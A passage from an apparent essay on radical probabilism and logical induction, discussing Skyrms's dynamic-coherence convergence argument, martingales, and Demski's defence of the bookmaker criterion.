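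A more traditional argument proves convergence for radical probabilists, but the result is weaker. Skyrms argued that *dynamic coherence*, roughly the requirement that a planned series of belief changes should not expose someone to a sure loss, is enough for convergence. Dynamic coherence requires a reasoner's present belief to always equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. If the reasoner meets this requirement and its probabilities for those later beliefs are countably additive, its beliefs form a martingale. The martingale theorem then applies whether or not the changes come from conditioning.

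But this is only the probability-one guarantee that the reasoner with two coin hypotheses already has. A guarantee that covers every stream of evidence needs the harsher standard, under which a reasoner can be at fault for losing money in a way it gave no probability to.

The same reader wondered whether the talk of bookmakers was needed, since one could have just asked what a reasoner with limited time can come to know. Demski replied that the criterion came first and was the hard part, and that the algorithm followed soon after. Without the criterion, the algorithm's good properties would look like an unconnected list. This is a fair defence of using bets to find the theory, but it does not show that a reasoner who fails the criterion is irrational, since failing it may do no harm if nobody is there to trade.
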